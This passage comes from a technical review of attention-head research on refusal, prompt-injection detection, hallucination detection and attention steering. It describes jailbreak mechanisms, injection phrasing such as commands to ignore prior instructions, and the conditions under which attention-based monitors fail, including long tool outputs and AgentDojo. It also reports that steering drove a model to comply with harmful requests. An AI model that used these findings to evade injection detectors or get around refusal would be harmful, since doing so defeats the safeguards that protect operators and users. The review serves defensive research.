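*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) patched single heads' outputs from prompts that a model had answered into prompts it had refused. The most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests, and none of the 15 heads tested reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful ones. The paper patched only the last token, so it could have missed a head that acts earlier in the prompt. Still, these results fit poorly with the idea that one head usually determines whether the model refuses.

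### Choosing heads by where they attend

All these searches rank heads by their output or by the effect of removing them. A simpler approach is to pick the heads that attend most to some relevant text, such as the system prompt. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) reports that removing up to 20 heads chosen by their attention to the system prompt changed at most one of 39 to 50 refusals in each of three models.

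Attention can sometimes find heads involved in refusal. When a reasoning model answers without thinking first, its reasoning section is empty. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that this empty section helped distinguish refusals from compliant answers, and then looked for heads that attend strongly to it. Intervening on those heads changed a probe's score for refusal, which supports a causal role, although a probe score measures refusal less directly than the written answer does.

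Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, used both selection methods on six models. They compared pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", and measured how much more attention each head gave to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement. They call the heads with the largest increase "detection heads". They chose refusal heads by how strongly their outputs point along a refusal direction while the model answers.

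Chu and colleagues then removed detection heads and measured how much the refusal heads still contributed to refusal. As a control, they removed the same number of random components and averaged the results over ten random draws. Removing the detection heads weakened the refusal heads' contribution, so heads selected by attention can matter to refusal. Removing a set of feed-forward neurons aligned with the refusal direction weakened that contribution more.

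### Why the studies disagree

These selection rules measure different things. Heavy attention to the system prompt may have nothing to do with harm, because a head can attend to it just as much when the user asks for a recipe. The system prompt also usually contains the first tokens of the text, where attention sinks tend to form, so a head could rank near the top while copying almost no information. Chu and colleagues' rule avoids much of this problem by subtracting the attention in a matched harmless prompt. A head that gives the relevant word 0.70 of its attention in both prompts scores zero, while one that gives it 0.25 in the harmful prompt and 0.05 in the harmless one scores 0.20.

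The selection rule may also explain why Zhou and colleagues found important heads mostly in early layers while Huang and colleagues found them in middle and later ones. Ships measures a head's whole effect, including what later layers do with its output. A score based on the refusal direction favours heads whose own output points towards refusal. If early heads detect harmful content and later heads turn that signal into a refusal, as Chu and colleagues propose, both studies could be right about different stages.

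Flattening a head's attention can also replace its original signal with a new one. In an invented example, a head reads a ten-token request. The harmful token's value pushes towards refusal by 1, and each of the other nine pushes against it by 0.2. With 0.91 of its attention on the harmful token and 0.01 on each of the others, the head adds 0.89 towards refusal. Setting its output to zero removes this contribution, whereas flattening its attention changes it to −0.08, a slight push against refusal. The large effects of flattening in Llama 2 could therefore come partly from a misleading signal that flattening introduced. The control with all 1,024 heads shows that flattening most heads does little, but not whether the important heads are normally necessary.

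When researchers remove only a few heads, the rest of the model can compensate, which hides the role of those heads. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this redundancy is why shrinking the outputs had so little effect in Llama 2. SafeSeek adjusts all its masks together, so it can remove a component along with its substitutes. This makes it better at finding everything that can support refusal, but the set it finds may include backups that contribute little in an intact model. A small set of heads found by Ships therefore doesn't contradict a larger set found by SafeSeek.

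Counting refusals can also hide an effect. Suppose a model that always picks its most likely answer refuses a request with a probability of 0.999, and removing some heads lowers this to 0.70. The model still refuses, so the count doesn't change. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, recommends a continuous measure that isn't already near its limit, along with matched controls on data not used to choose the heads. It also found that code can easily remove the wrong thing. If the code removes part of an attention module's output after the output matrix has mixed the heads together, it doesn't isolate any single head. Both positive and null results need a check that the code removed the intended head.

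### Training that spreads refusal over more heads

If refusal depends on too few heads, training could make it depend on more. Huang and colleagues tried this with a method they call Attention Head-level Dropout. They trained four chat models on their own responses to 256 harmful instructions while switching off each head with a probability of one half, so the models couldn't rely on any particular few. They also trained the models on ordinary instructions with all heads active, to preserve their abilities. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers under three automated jailbreak attacks, before and after training.

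| Model | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama 3 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

These are large improvements with small side effects. No score on seven tests of ability fell by more than 2.5 points, and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful rose by at most 2 points. After training, harmful answers also increased more slowly as Huang and colleagues removed heads. But dropout trains a model to cope with missing heads, so this result is unsurprising.

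The paper doesn't report results for the same training without dropout. The extra refusal training alone might have produced much of the protection against jailbreaks, so we can't tell how much came from spreading refusal over more heads. The results support using the method as a defence against these attacks, but they don't yet support the explanation that the attacks worked because refusal was concentrated in a few heads.

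Strengthening components is another option. When Chu and colleagues increased the outputs of detection heads, refusal heads and the related neurons, the average share of safe responses under an automated attack rose from 43.2% to 69.7%. Accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7%, but these benchmarks don't measure whether the models also refused more harmless requests. Strengthening any one of the three groups helped, though less than strengthening all of them, so the result doesn't mean that refusal depends only on the selected heads.

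Studying heads can also help choose training data. Yin and colleagues selected 700 examples where the probe's refusal score fell most before the answer, and fine-tuned two reasoning models on them. The rate of harmful answers fell from 19–38% to 3–6%. Training on the full set of about 40,000 examples gave slightly lower rates of 1–2.5%. This use doesn't require the suppression heads to be the true cause of the drop, because the method selects examples by the drop itself.

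Protecting a supposed safety circuit during later training is riskier. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to be more helpful, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its share of harmless responses from 95.0% to 89.3%, while their method kept it at about 94%. But they describe the method both as leaving the circuit unchanged and as changing only the circuit, so it is unclear which kind of protection worked. Even if they froze the circuit, training could still change the information it receives or how later layers use its output.

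Developers who edit or train "safety heads" can reasonably claim the change in behaviour they measured for the kinds of requests and attacks they tested. To support claims about the heads themselves, they also need to compare them with random heads and, if the heads are supposed to determine whether the model refuses, run Quirke's transfer test. None of these studies shows that protecting a short list of heads would be enough to protect refusal.

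## Detecting attacks and errors from attention patterns

Building a detector on attention weights should be easier than finding the heads that control refusal, because a detector needs only a reliable correlation. But an unexplained correlation may disappear when the inputs change. Attention-based detectors have been very accurate on text similar to what their designers used, but often much less accurate on other text.

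### Attention Tracker

The best-known detector uses attention at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its answer. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that some heads shift their attention at this position from the user's instruction to the data when the prompt contains an injection. They call this the distraction effect.

Their method first selects the heads that show the effect most clearly. They gave a model the instruction to say a random word, followed by one of 30 random sentences that GPT-4 had written. To create attacks, they appended a command to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. For each head, they calculated the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its attention to the instruction, and kept the head if

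$$(\mu_{\text{harmless}} - 4\,\sigma_{\text{harmless}}) - (\mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\,\sigma_{\text{attack}}) > 0$$

For example, a head with means of 0.60 and 0.20 and standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05 passes, because 0.48 is greater than 0.40. If the first standard deviation were 0.06, the head would fail, because 0.36 is less than 0.40. In Llama-3-8B, only three of the 1,024 heads pass, or about 0.3%.

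The detector then computes a focus score, which is the average over the selected heads H of

$$\text{focus}_h = \frac{A_h(I)}{A_h(I) + A_h(D)}$$

Here A(I) is the head's total attention to the instruction and A(D) is its total attention to the data. The detector flags the prompt if the focus score is below a chosen threshold. Hung and colleagues' paper uses A(I) alone, but their public code divides it by A(I) + A(D), as Kawasaki and Lee point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*.

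In the original tests, the focus score separated attacks from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, its AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00 on the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on the deepset benchmark. Two detectors that companies had trained on large collections of attacks each did well on only one of the benchmarks. Selecting heads raised Llama-3-8B's AUROC on deepset from 0.821 with all heads to 0.986.

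The examples in deepset have no separate user instruction, so Hung and colleagues put "Say xxxxxx" in front of each one, which is almost the same instruction they had used to select the heads. When they tried other instructions on a small Qwen model, the AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.98, so the similarity probably helped only a little. But the prompts were still short and simply structured, unlike the material an agent collects from its tools.

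### Long tool outputs

The focus score can fall without any attack. Suppose a selected head gives 0.30 of its attention to the instruction, 0.10 to a short message and the remaining 0.60 to an attention sink at the start of the prompt. The focus score is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If the agent retrieves a long, harmless list of bank transactions instead of the message, the list might receive 0.60 of the attention and the sink 0.10. The instruction still receives 0.30, but the focus score is now 0.30/0.90, or 0.33, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the list.

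An injection hidden in the list might lower the instruction's share to 0.28 and the score to 0.31, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.33 in the harmless case. Using A(I) alone would avoid the false alarm in this example, but not in general. The weights sum to 1, so the instruction's share must fall if the data receives enough attention.

In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee reported the first test of Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with injections inside structured tool outputs. In Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of harmless and injected prompts largely overlapped. The prompts were much longer than those in deepset. Kawasaki and Lee suspect that length and structure caused the overlap, but they didn't vary them separately. Hung and colleagues had varied data length in Llama-3-8B and found that it made little difference, so structure may matter as much as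 length.

Kawasaki and Lee also tried to improve the detector. Their version, AttnDA, uses the focus of every head and learns a weight for each one. Apart from a small correction that prevents extreme values, the weight is

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_{h,\text{attack}} - \mu_{h,\text{harmless}}}{\sigma^2_{h,\text{attack}} + \sigma^2_{h,\text{harmless}}}$$

The detector adds up each head's focus multiplied by its weight, and a higher total indicates an attack. The table gives the average AUROC over the same five models. The detectors in the first two columns of results were trained on synthetic examples like those in the original method, and those in the last two were trained on separate examples from the same benchmark.

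| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, synthetic examples | AttnDA, synthetic examples | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Attention Tracker performed close to chance on AgentDojo even with heads selected on AgentDojo examples, while AttnDA reached 0.94. The difference probably comes from heads that give the instruction a larger share of attention under attack. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads did this, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all of them. Suppose one head's focus on the instruction falls from 0.6 to 0.5 under attack and another's rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Their average stays at 0.45, but AttnDA gives the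 first head a negative weight and the second a positive one, so both changes raise its score.

These figures are rough, because Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples in total. Attention Tracker's result ranged from 0.39 in one model to 0.83 in another. For AttnDA's 0.94, they give a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00, which doesn't include the uncertainty from training on so few examples. When they resampled the training data, the direction of the change was unstable in about a quarter of Qwen's heads.

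The improvement also didn't carry over from other kinds of text. AttnDA reached only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo when trained on any of the other three benchmarks. In Qwen, the weights it learned from AgentDojo had almost nothing in common with those it learned from the other benchmarks. A more flexible version, which also modelled how heads in the same layer vary together, reached 0.98 on AgentDojo but only 0.26 to 0.57 on the others. Attention patterns in agent tasks evidently contain information about attacks, but an operator needs examples from the intended application to find it. Fitting those examples more closely can make the detector worse everywhere else.

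Attention still transferred better than the alternative that Kawasaki and Lee tried, a classifier that uses the model's last hidden state. Averaged over all pairs of different training and test benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.58 for this classifier, 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. But one of the benchmarks, LLMail-Inject, may overstate how well the attention methods work. It contains only attacks, so Kawasaki and Lee had a language model remove the injection from each email to create a harmless version. This made the harmless emails shorter, so a score that falls as the data gets longer could separate the two groups partly by length.

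### Successful and failed injections

A detector could also be inaccurate because it measures a different event from the one in the labels, such as an injection's presence instead of its success. Also in October 2026, Gupta and Tembey tested Attention Tracker and four other methods separately on successful and failed attacks. They used 2,000 attacks for each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Another language model judged that 800 of Qwen's answers and 569 of Gemma's had materially followed the injected instruction.

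The table gives the AUROC of three of the methods, each measured against the same 1,000 harmless prompts. PIShield is a classifier trained to use the residual stream at the last token to detect whether an injection is present. The exposure probe is a similar classifier trained on agent tasks.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
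| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

Attention Tracker detected successful attacks much better than failed ones, while PIShield did the opposite. Across all attacks, Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma, so a test that didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones would have made it look mediocre. The first and third columns matter most for an operator who mainly wants to stop a model from obeying an attacker.

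Gupta and Tembey suggest that attention works well here because the model has to use the untrusted text to follow it. That is plausible and agrees with Hung and colleagues' observation that the more successful types of attack drew more attention away from the instruction. But the successful and failed attacks were different texts, and any difference in their wording, length, source or type could have changed both the attention and the outcome.

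The way Gupta and Tembey strengthened their attacks may also confound their results. They replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with successful versions that ended with an added passage beginning "Treat the instruction in the external record as the controlling request." This passage could draw attention by itself, and it appears in 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma.

An AUROC is the average share of harmless prompts that each attack outscores, so we can calculate how much these replacements could matter. Even if all 234 replacements on Gemma outscored every harmless prompt, the other 335 successful attacks would average 0.81, compared with 0.636 for the failed ones. For Qwen, the remaining successful attacks would average at least 0.945. The replacements therefore can't explain the whole gap, although the other differences between the texts still might.

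The results are good evidence that the focus score predicts whether these models follow an injection, at least in the single prompt template that Gupta and Tembey used. They are much weaker evidence that the injection influences the model through the measured attention. A model might begin to treat the injected text as its task in early layers, and the selected heads might attend to the text as a result. A better test would compare attacks that are similar in length and wording but differ in outcome. It would then use attention knockout, with a matched control, to check whether the attacks depend on the selected heads' attention to the injected text.

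Training detectors on attack outcomes can also help. Gupta and Tembey cite results from BASIS, whose classifiers also use attention patterns. Its score for the presence of an injection separated attacks from harmless inputs perfectly, but separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.707. A classifier trained on outcomes reached 0.953 on the same task. The labels used to train an attention-based detector therefore strongly affect what it predicts.

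This may also explain part of the poor result on AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee counted every prompt with an injection as an attack, whether or not the model followed it. If their models ignored most of the injections, an AUROC not far above 0.5 would be less surprising, but we can't tell because they don't report whether the models followed them.

### Classifiers that use more of the attention pattern

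Detectors can also make errors because tool outputs often contain legitimate instructions. A grammar checker may tell a writing assistant to "use active voice", and a detector that reacts to any instruction would flag this. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a classifier to distinguish between instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, and text with no relevant instruction.

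Attention Tracker uses only the attention from the last token. AlignSentinel uses the attention in all heads from every token of the untrusted text to every token of the higher-priority instruction. One version averages these weights over all token pairs and passes the averages, one per head, to a small neural network. The other version applies part of the network to each token pair before averaging, so an unusual pattern in a few tokens is less likely to disappear in the average.

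On a benchmark that Jia and colleagues created with GPT-4o, both versions flagged at most 3% of harmless inputs and missed at most 5% of attacks in each of three models, averaged over eight application areas. Attention Tracker missed between 49% and 95% of the benchmark's direct attacks, depending on the area. These attacks were unlike the ones it was designed for. For example, a system prompt might tell the model to avoid infinite loops in its code, and the user's message might then allow them.

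The three classes explain only a small part of AlignSentinel's advantage. Jia and colleagues also trained a version that only separated conflicting instructions from everything else, and it was nearly as accurate, so most of the gain must come from training on attention patterns from similar examples. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test examples for each class with the same kinds of prompts, so the classifier may have learned differences in style between classes. On 100 examples from Open-Prompt-Injection, the version that averages first still caught every attack but flagged 3% to 15% of the harmless inputs. The other version flagged at most 6% and missed at most 5% of attacks.

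The defence that Zhong and colleagues published in December 2025 removes only the injected tokens. It measures how much the first 32 tokens of the model's answer attend to each token of the retrieved data, in every attention head. It combines these values using learned weights, first across the answer tokens and then across the heads, and a small network estimates whether each retrieved token belongs to an injection. The defence then smooths the estimates over five neighbouring tokens and reports an attack if it classifies more than five tokens in a row as injected.

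On the paper's own test set, the detector classified 97.9% to 99.6% of texts correctly, depending on the model. Removing the suspicious tokens lowered the attack success rate from 61–86% to at most 0.2%. On five combinations of tasks absent from the training data, accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%. In the worst case, the detector missed 35% of the attacks. Removing tokens also sometimes made the model's answers worse. In grammar correction, where one missing word can spoil the result, a judge preferred the model's answer to the cleaned text over its answer to the original harmless text in only 2% to 17% of cases; 50% would mean no loss.

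The detector works considerably better once the answer has begun. In one model, accuracy was 81% with the first answer token, 93% with two and 98% with 16. This fits the finding that attention is most informative when the model is using the injected text. However, 32 tokens may be enough for an agent to write a complete tool command, so the operator has to hold the answer back until the check is finished. Attention Tracker, by contrast, can flag a prompt before the model has written anything.

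### Hallucinations and attention sinks

Attention can help to detect mistakes as well as attacks. A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or has no support in the given text. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector called SinkProbe that measures how strongly attention concentrates on a few tokens. For a text of T tokens, numbered from 0, the sink score of token i in one head is the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens:

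$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T-1} A_{u,i}$$

Suppose the second token of a three-token text gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to itself, and the third gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to the three tokens in order. The first token can attend only to itself, so its sink score, the average attention it receives from itself and later tokens, is (1 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3, or 0.83. The other two tokens score 0.15 and 0.20. SinkProbe passes the highest scores in each head, without their token positions, to a linear classifier.

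Across four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. SinkProbe was the best of seven attention-based methods in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, usually by about 1%, which is often less than the variation between repeated tests. The other methods may be so close because they use much of the same information. One, for instance, scores each token by its sink score minus its attention to itself.

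Binkowski and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on separate examples from the same set of questions, so the results don't show how well it would work on other questions. This gap is important because the injection detectors transferred so badly to AgentDojo. The classifier might also partly measure the length of the text, since longer texts have more tokens to attend to. Comparing it with a classifier that uses only length would show how much this matters.

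It is also unclear why sinks are related to wrong answers. The strongest sink is nearly always in the prompt, usually at its first token, but the weaker ones that improve the detector are often in the answer. The classifier seems to rely most on sinks with large value vectors, which can change a head's output considerably. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that the model is drawing less on the text in its context, but they describe the signal as a correlation and propose testing whether changing the sinks reduces hallucinations. A detector can be used to warn users without that test, but the current evidence doesn't show that suppressing sinks would prevent hallucinations.

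### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most benchmarks contain a large share of attacks, while an agent in ordinary use may meet very few. If a fraction p of inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,(1 - \text{miss rate})}{p\,(1 - \text{miss rate}) + (1-p) \times \text{false alarm rate}}$$

Suppose an agent processes one million tool outputs and one in 1,000 contains an injection. The table applies three pairs of error rates from the tests above to this case. Zhong and colleagues measured the first and third on their own test set with Llama-3-8B. The second comes from testing AlignSentinel's averaging version on Open-Prompt-Injection with Llama-3.1-8B.

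| Detector | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 14.04% | 19.50% | 805 | 140,260 | 0.6% |
| AlignSentinel, averaging version | 15% | 0% | 1,000 | 149,850 | 0.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues' defence | 0.84% | 0.42% | 996 | 8,392 | 10.6% |

Even the most accurate of the three produces more than eight false alarms for every real attack, and its false alarm rate reached 21.5% on unfamiliar tasks. If each alarm stopped the agent, the first two detectors would interrupt about one in seven harmless steps. They could still be useful if an alarm only triggered a slower second check, because they would reduce the number of outputs that need checking by about 85%.

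A detector can have a high AUROC and still have this problem. Two detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.95. If the first scores 95% of attacks above every harmless input and the other 5% below every harmless input, it can catch 95% of attacks with no false alarms. If the second scores 5% of harmless inputs above every attack and the rest below, it must flag that 5% to catch any attack, which means about 50,000 false alarms in the example. An operator should therefore ask how many attacks a detector catches at a fixed, low false alarm rate, such as one in 1,000.

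Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes thousands of harmless examples from the intended application. InjecAgent, as Kawasaki and Lee used it, contains 992 attacks but only 16 harmless examples, so a single false alarm means a rate of about 6%. Error rates may also be higher when attackers adapt their text to the detector.

Hallucinations are much more common than attacks, so a less accurate detector can still be useful for catching them. In Binkowski and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, the models got between 12% and 25% of the answers wrong. If 250 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, it raises 150 correct alarms and 150 false ones. That might be good enough to decide which answers to check. If a detector flagged 60% of attacks and 20% of harmless inputs, and one input in 1,000 was an attack, only 0.3% of its alarms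 would be correct.

### Access to the weights

Hung and colleagues say their detector, Attention Tracker, adds almost no computation because the model computes attention weights anyway. But most systems never store those weights, because they use fast attention kernels, programs for graphics processors that compute a head's output in small pieces and discard the weights along the way. Gupta and Tembey had to run Attention Tracker with a slower implementation of attention because the fast ones don't return the weights.

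The slower implementation also needs far more memory because it stores a full table of weights for every head. At 2,048 tokens, Kawasaki and Lee saw peak memory rise from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, compared with 2.2 for the classifier that uses hidden states. The table grows with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt of 32,768 tokens is 16 times as long, so its table is 256 times as large, and the additional 7.9 gigabytes would become about 2,000. Long tool outputs, which already make the focus score less reliable, therefore also need the most memory to check.

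Better software could remove most of this overhead for some detectors. Attention Tracker uses only the last token's attention weights, which are one row of each table, and a program that computed just that row would need very little memory. Zhong and colleagues' defence needs up to 32 rows. SinkProbe needs averages over the whole table, so Binkowski and colleagues say it would require a specialised kernel to run efficiently.

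Hybrid models have fewer attention weights to measure. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, only ten of the 40 layers have full attention. Attention Tracker still had its best result for detecting successful attacks on this model, so a few attention layers can be enough for detection. But a detector that relies on attention weights can't measure what passes between positions in the other 30 layers.

Customers who use a model through a company's interface usually have no access to the model's weights. The company could run the detector itself or publish only the focus score. Zhong and colleagues also suggest that customers run a smaller open model on the same text and use its attention weights. That may be enough to find a suspicious passage, much as AttnTrace used Llama's weights to trace GPT-5's output. This approach is less suitable for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because the smaller model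 may follow an injection that the larger one ignores, or vice versa.

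## Steering attention to make models safer

A detector can only warn an operator that something has gone wrong. Attention steering tries to prevent the failure by making the right text weigh more. The simplest form adds a bias B to the score of every token in a chosen passage. If the passage holds a share w of one position's attention in one head, its new share is

$$w' = \frac{w\,e^{B}}{w\,e^{B} + (1 - w)}$$

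If the steered text starts with a 0.10 share of attention and the bias B is 2, e^B is 7.39, so the new share is 0.739 / (0.739 + 0.9), or about 0.45. The share for the rest of the text falls from 0.90 to 0.55. Steering therefore always takes attention away from something, which may be the user's question. Unlike a complete mask, a finite bias leaves every connection open.

### Three rules for boosting an instruction

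PASTA steers only some heads. To choose them, a developer steers the heads one at a time on sample tasks and keeps those that help. In the chosen heads, PASTA multiplies e^score by a small number, such as 0.01, for all text outside the marked passage. Multiplying by 0.01 is the same as lowering the score by about 4.6.

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, which adds a bias of log(ψ_target / ψ) in every head where the passage's share of attention, ψ, is below the target, ψ_target. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstABoost, which adds a constant bias in every head and layer, whatever the share. The table gives the share of attention that an instruction would receive under each rule.

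| Share before steering | PASTA, in a chosen head (factor 0.01) | SpotLight (target 0.30) | InstABoost (bias 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.007 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

SpotLight makes its largest changes in heads that gave the instruction little attention, while InstABoost's constant bias hardly affects them. Guardieiro and colleagues consider this small effect on irrelevant heads a reason to apply the bias to every head. SpotLight also falls slightly short of its target, because raising the instruction's scores also raises the total by which the softmax divides. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the instruction's new share of attention lies between ψ_target / (1 + ψ_target) and ψ_target.

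In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, steering one head in one layer, or all heads in one layer, often made the model follow instructions worse than no steering did. Steering all heads in all layers worked best.

InstABoost comes with a theory of why boosting should help. Guardieiro and colleagues treat a transformer layer as a system that applies if–then rules, where attention determines how much each rule counts. Suppose that m rules from the instruction and k rules from the rest of the text apply at some step. To override the instruction, the competing text must then push harder than before by a factor of about

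$$\frac{m\,e^{B} + k}{m + k}$$

With two instruction rules, eight competing rules and a bias of 2, the factor is 2.28. With 98 competing rules it is only 1.13, so the theory predicts little protection in long contexts, where it is often needed most. The theory also assumes that all applicable rules have equal scores before the boost. An attacker may be able to write text with a higher score, and a score 2 higher would exactly cancel a bias of 2.

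Guardieiro and colleagues tested the theory on a small model trained on logic problems. With larger biases, disruptive text had to be repeated more times to break the model's reasoning. Accuracy on undisturbed problems fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. This supports the theory in a setting very close to its assumptions, but a language model may not work this way.

### Safety results and side effects

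SpotLight has better evidence for safety. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested it on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, always with a target of 0.1. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the models followed every instruction in a prompt an average of 43% of the time without steering, 44% with PASTA and 51% with SpotLight. In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by 18.2% without steering and by 9.3% with SpotLight.

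In the refusal test, each model received a system prompt that listed forbidden topics and told it to answer requests about them with "I cannot answer". SpotLight increased refusals of any kind by 6.2% on average and refusals in the prescribed words by 9.7%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the increases were 9.4% and 28.3%, which means much of that model's gain came from following the wording rather than from stopping harmful answers.

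Some models refused more harmful requests with PASTA than with SpotLight, but PASTA made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless request in a set designed to resemble attacks. With SpotLight, models answered slightly more of these harmless requests on average, though two models answered slightly fewer. When Venkateswaran and Contractor raised SpotLight's attention target, models refused more harmful requests but answered noticeably fewer harmless ones.

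The InstABoost results are easy to misread. Guardieiro and colleagues compared the three methods on 15 tasks in Llama-3-8B, and the table gives the average success rate for each task type.

| Method | Power- or wealth-seeking persona | Expressing an emotion | Answering harmful requests | Answering questions | Reducing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.000 | 0.625 | 0.640 |
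| PASTA | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.000 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| SpotLight | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.025 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| InstABoost | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.620 |

For harmful requests, a high score means that the model complied. The instruction told the model to answer even if the answer was harmful. The model never complied without a boost, but it complied 59% of the time with InstABoost. This is strong evidence that InstABoost can control the model's behavior, but not that it makes the model safer. An operator who boosts a passage containing an attacker's text would strengthen the attack. On toxicity, the most clearly protective task, InstABoost did no better than the same kind of instruction without a boost.

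The compliance also may not have come specifically from attention to the instruction. In the same comparison, a baseline that steered the model's internal state at random scored 0.825 on harmful requests, higher than any other method. Evidently, many kinds of disturbance can stop this model from refusing.

The two methods have different side effects. When asked to define art while expressing sadness, the model with SpotLight at a target of 0.4 described its sadness and ignored the question. With InstABoost at its strongest setting, it still answered, though less fluently. Guardieiro and colleagues conclude that InstABoost preserves relevance better. That may be true, but they didn't compare the methods at equal strength. Their main results used SpotLight targets of at most 0.3, below the 0.4 in this example. To compare side effects, they placed InstABoost multipliers of 3 to 19 on the same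 scale as SpotLight targets of 0.1 to 0.9, although the two settings can move very different amounts of attention.

Their explanation for SpotLight's loss of relevance also has a gap, because it relies on a theorem that assumes the instruction's share of attention is at least the target. When SpotLight intervenes, its rule leaves that share at or below the target. The first row of the table of shares suggests a simpler explanation. SpotLight forces attention to the instruction in heads that normally ignore it, and some of those heads may be the ones that process the question.

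Steering also takes extra time and memory. SpotLight increased the average time per IFEval answer from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 5.0 to 5.3 seconds in Granite 3.1 8B. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that PASTA added about a second per example and nearly doubled memory use, because it needs the full table of attention weights.

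Their alternative, SEKA, changes the keys of the marked tokens before the model computes any scores, so it works with fast attention kernels. It first compares the keys of the same passage when the prompt asks a relevant question and when it asks an irrelevant one. From this comparison it learns a matrix P that picks out directions in the key linked to relevance. In simplified form, the edit and its effect on a score are

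$$k' = k + g\,Pk \qquad\qquad \Delta\,\text{score} = \frac{g\,q^\top P k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here q is the query, k is the key, d is their length and g is the strength. SEKA added only about 0.03 seconds per example. But the change in score depends on the query, so the same g can move different amounts of attention. To measure how much attention moved, a researcher still needs a slower kernel.

### Attention Slipping

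Some researchers also use attention to explain why jailbreaks work. A typical jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with other text. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) measured how much attention each head gives the request from the last token of the prompt, then divided this by the attention the head gives the same request without the surrounding text. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio across heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 as an automated attack improved the added text.

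Hu and colleagues found similar falls in three other models and with two other kinds of attack. They conclude that models comply because their attention shifts away from the harmful request.

The added text stayed the same length throughout the attack, so its length can't explain the fall in attention to the request. But the fall could still be a side effect of the attack's influence on the answer, because text that strongly affects an answer often attracts attention, leaving less for the request.

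To study the other attacks, Hu and colleagues replaced varying amounts of the surrounding text with meaningless filler. With less filler, the attacks succeeded more often and attention slipped further. This doesn't separate the two explanations, because the filler removes what the attack says along with its ability to attract attention. Two existing defences that alter words in the prompt reduced both slipping and attack success, but those results don't separate the explanations either.

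Hu and colleagues then propose a defence called Attention Sharpening. It divides the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by a temperature T below 1, while keeping the prompt's total attention unchanged. This widens the gaps between scores, so attention concentrates on the tokens that already had the most. The table shows the effect of T = 0.5 on a head that splits its attention between the request and the surrounding text.

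| Score of request | Score of surrounding text | Request's weight before | Request's weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

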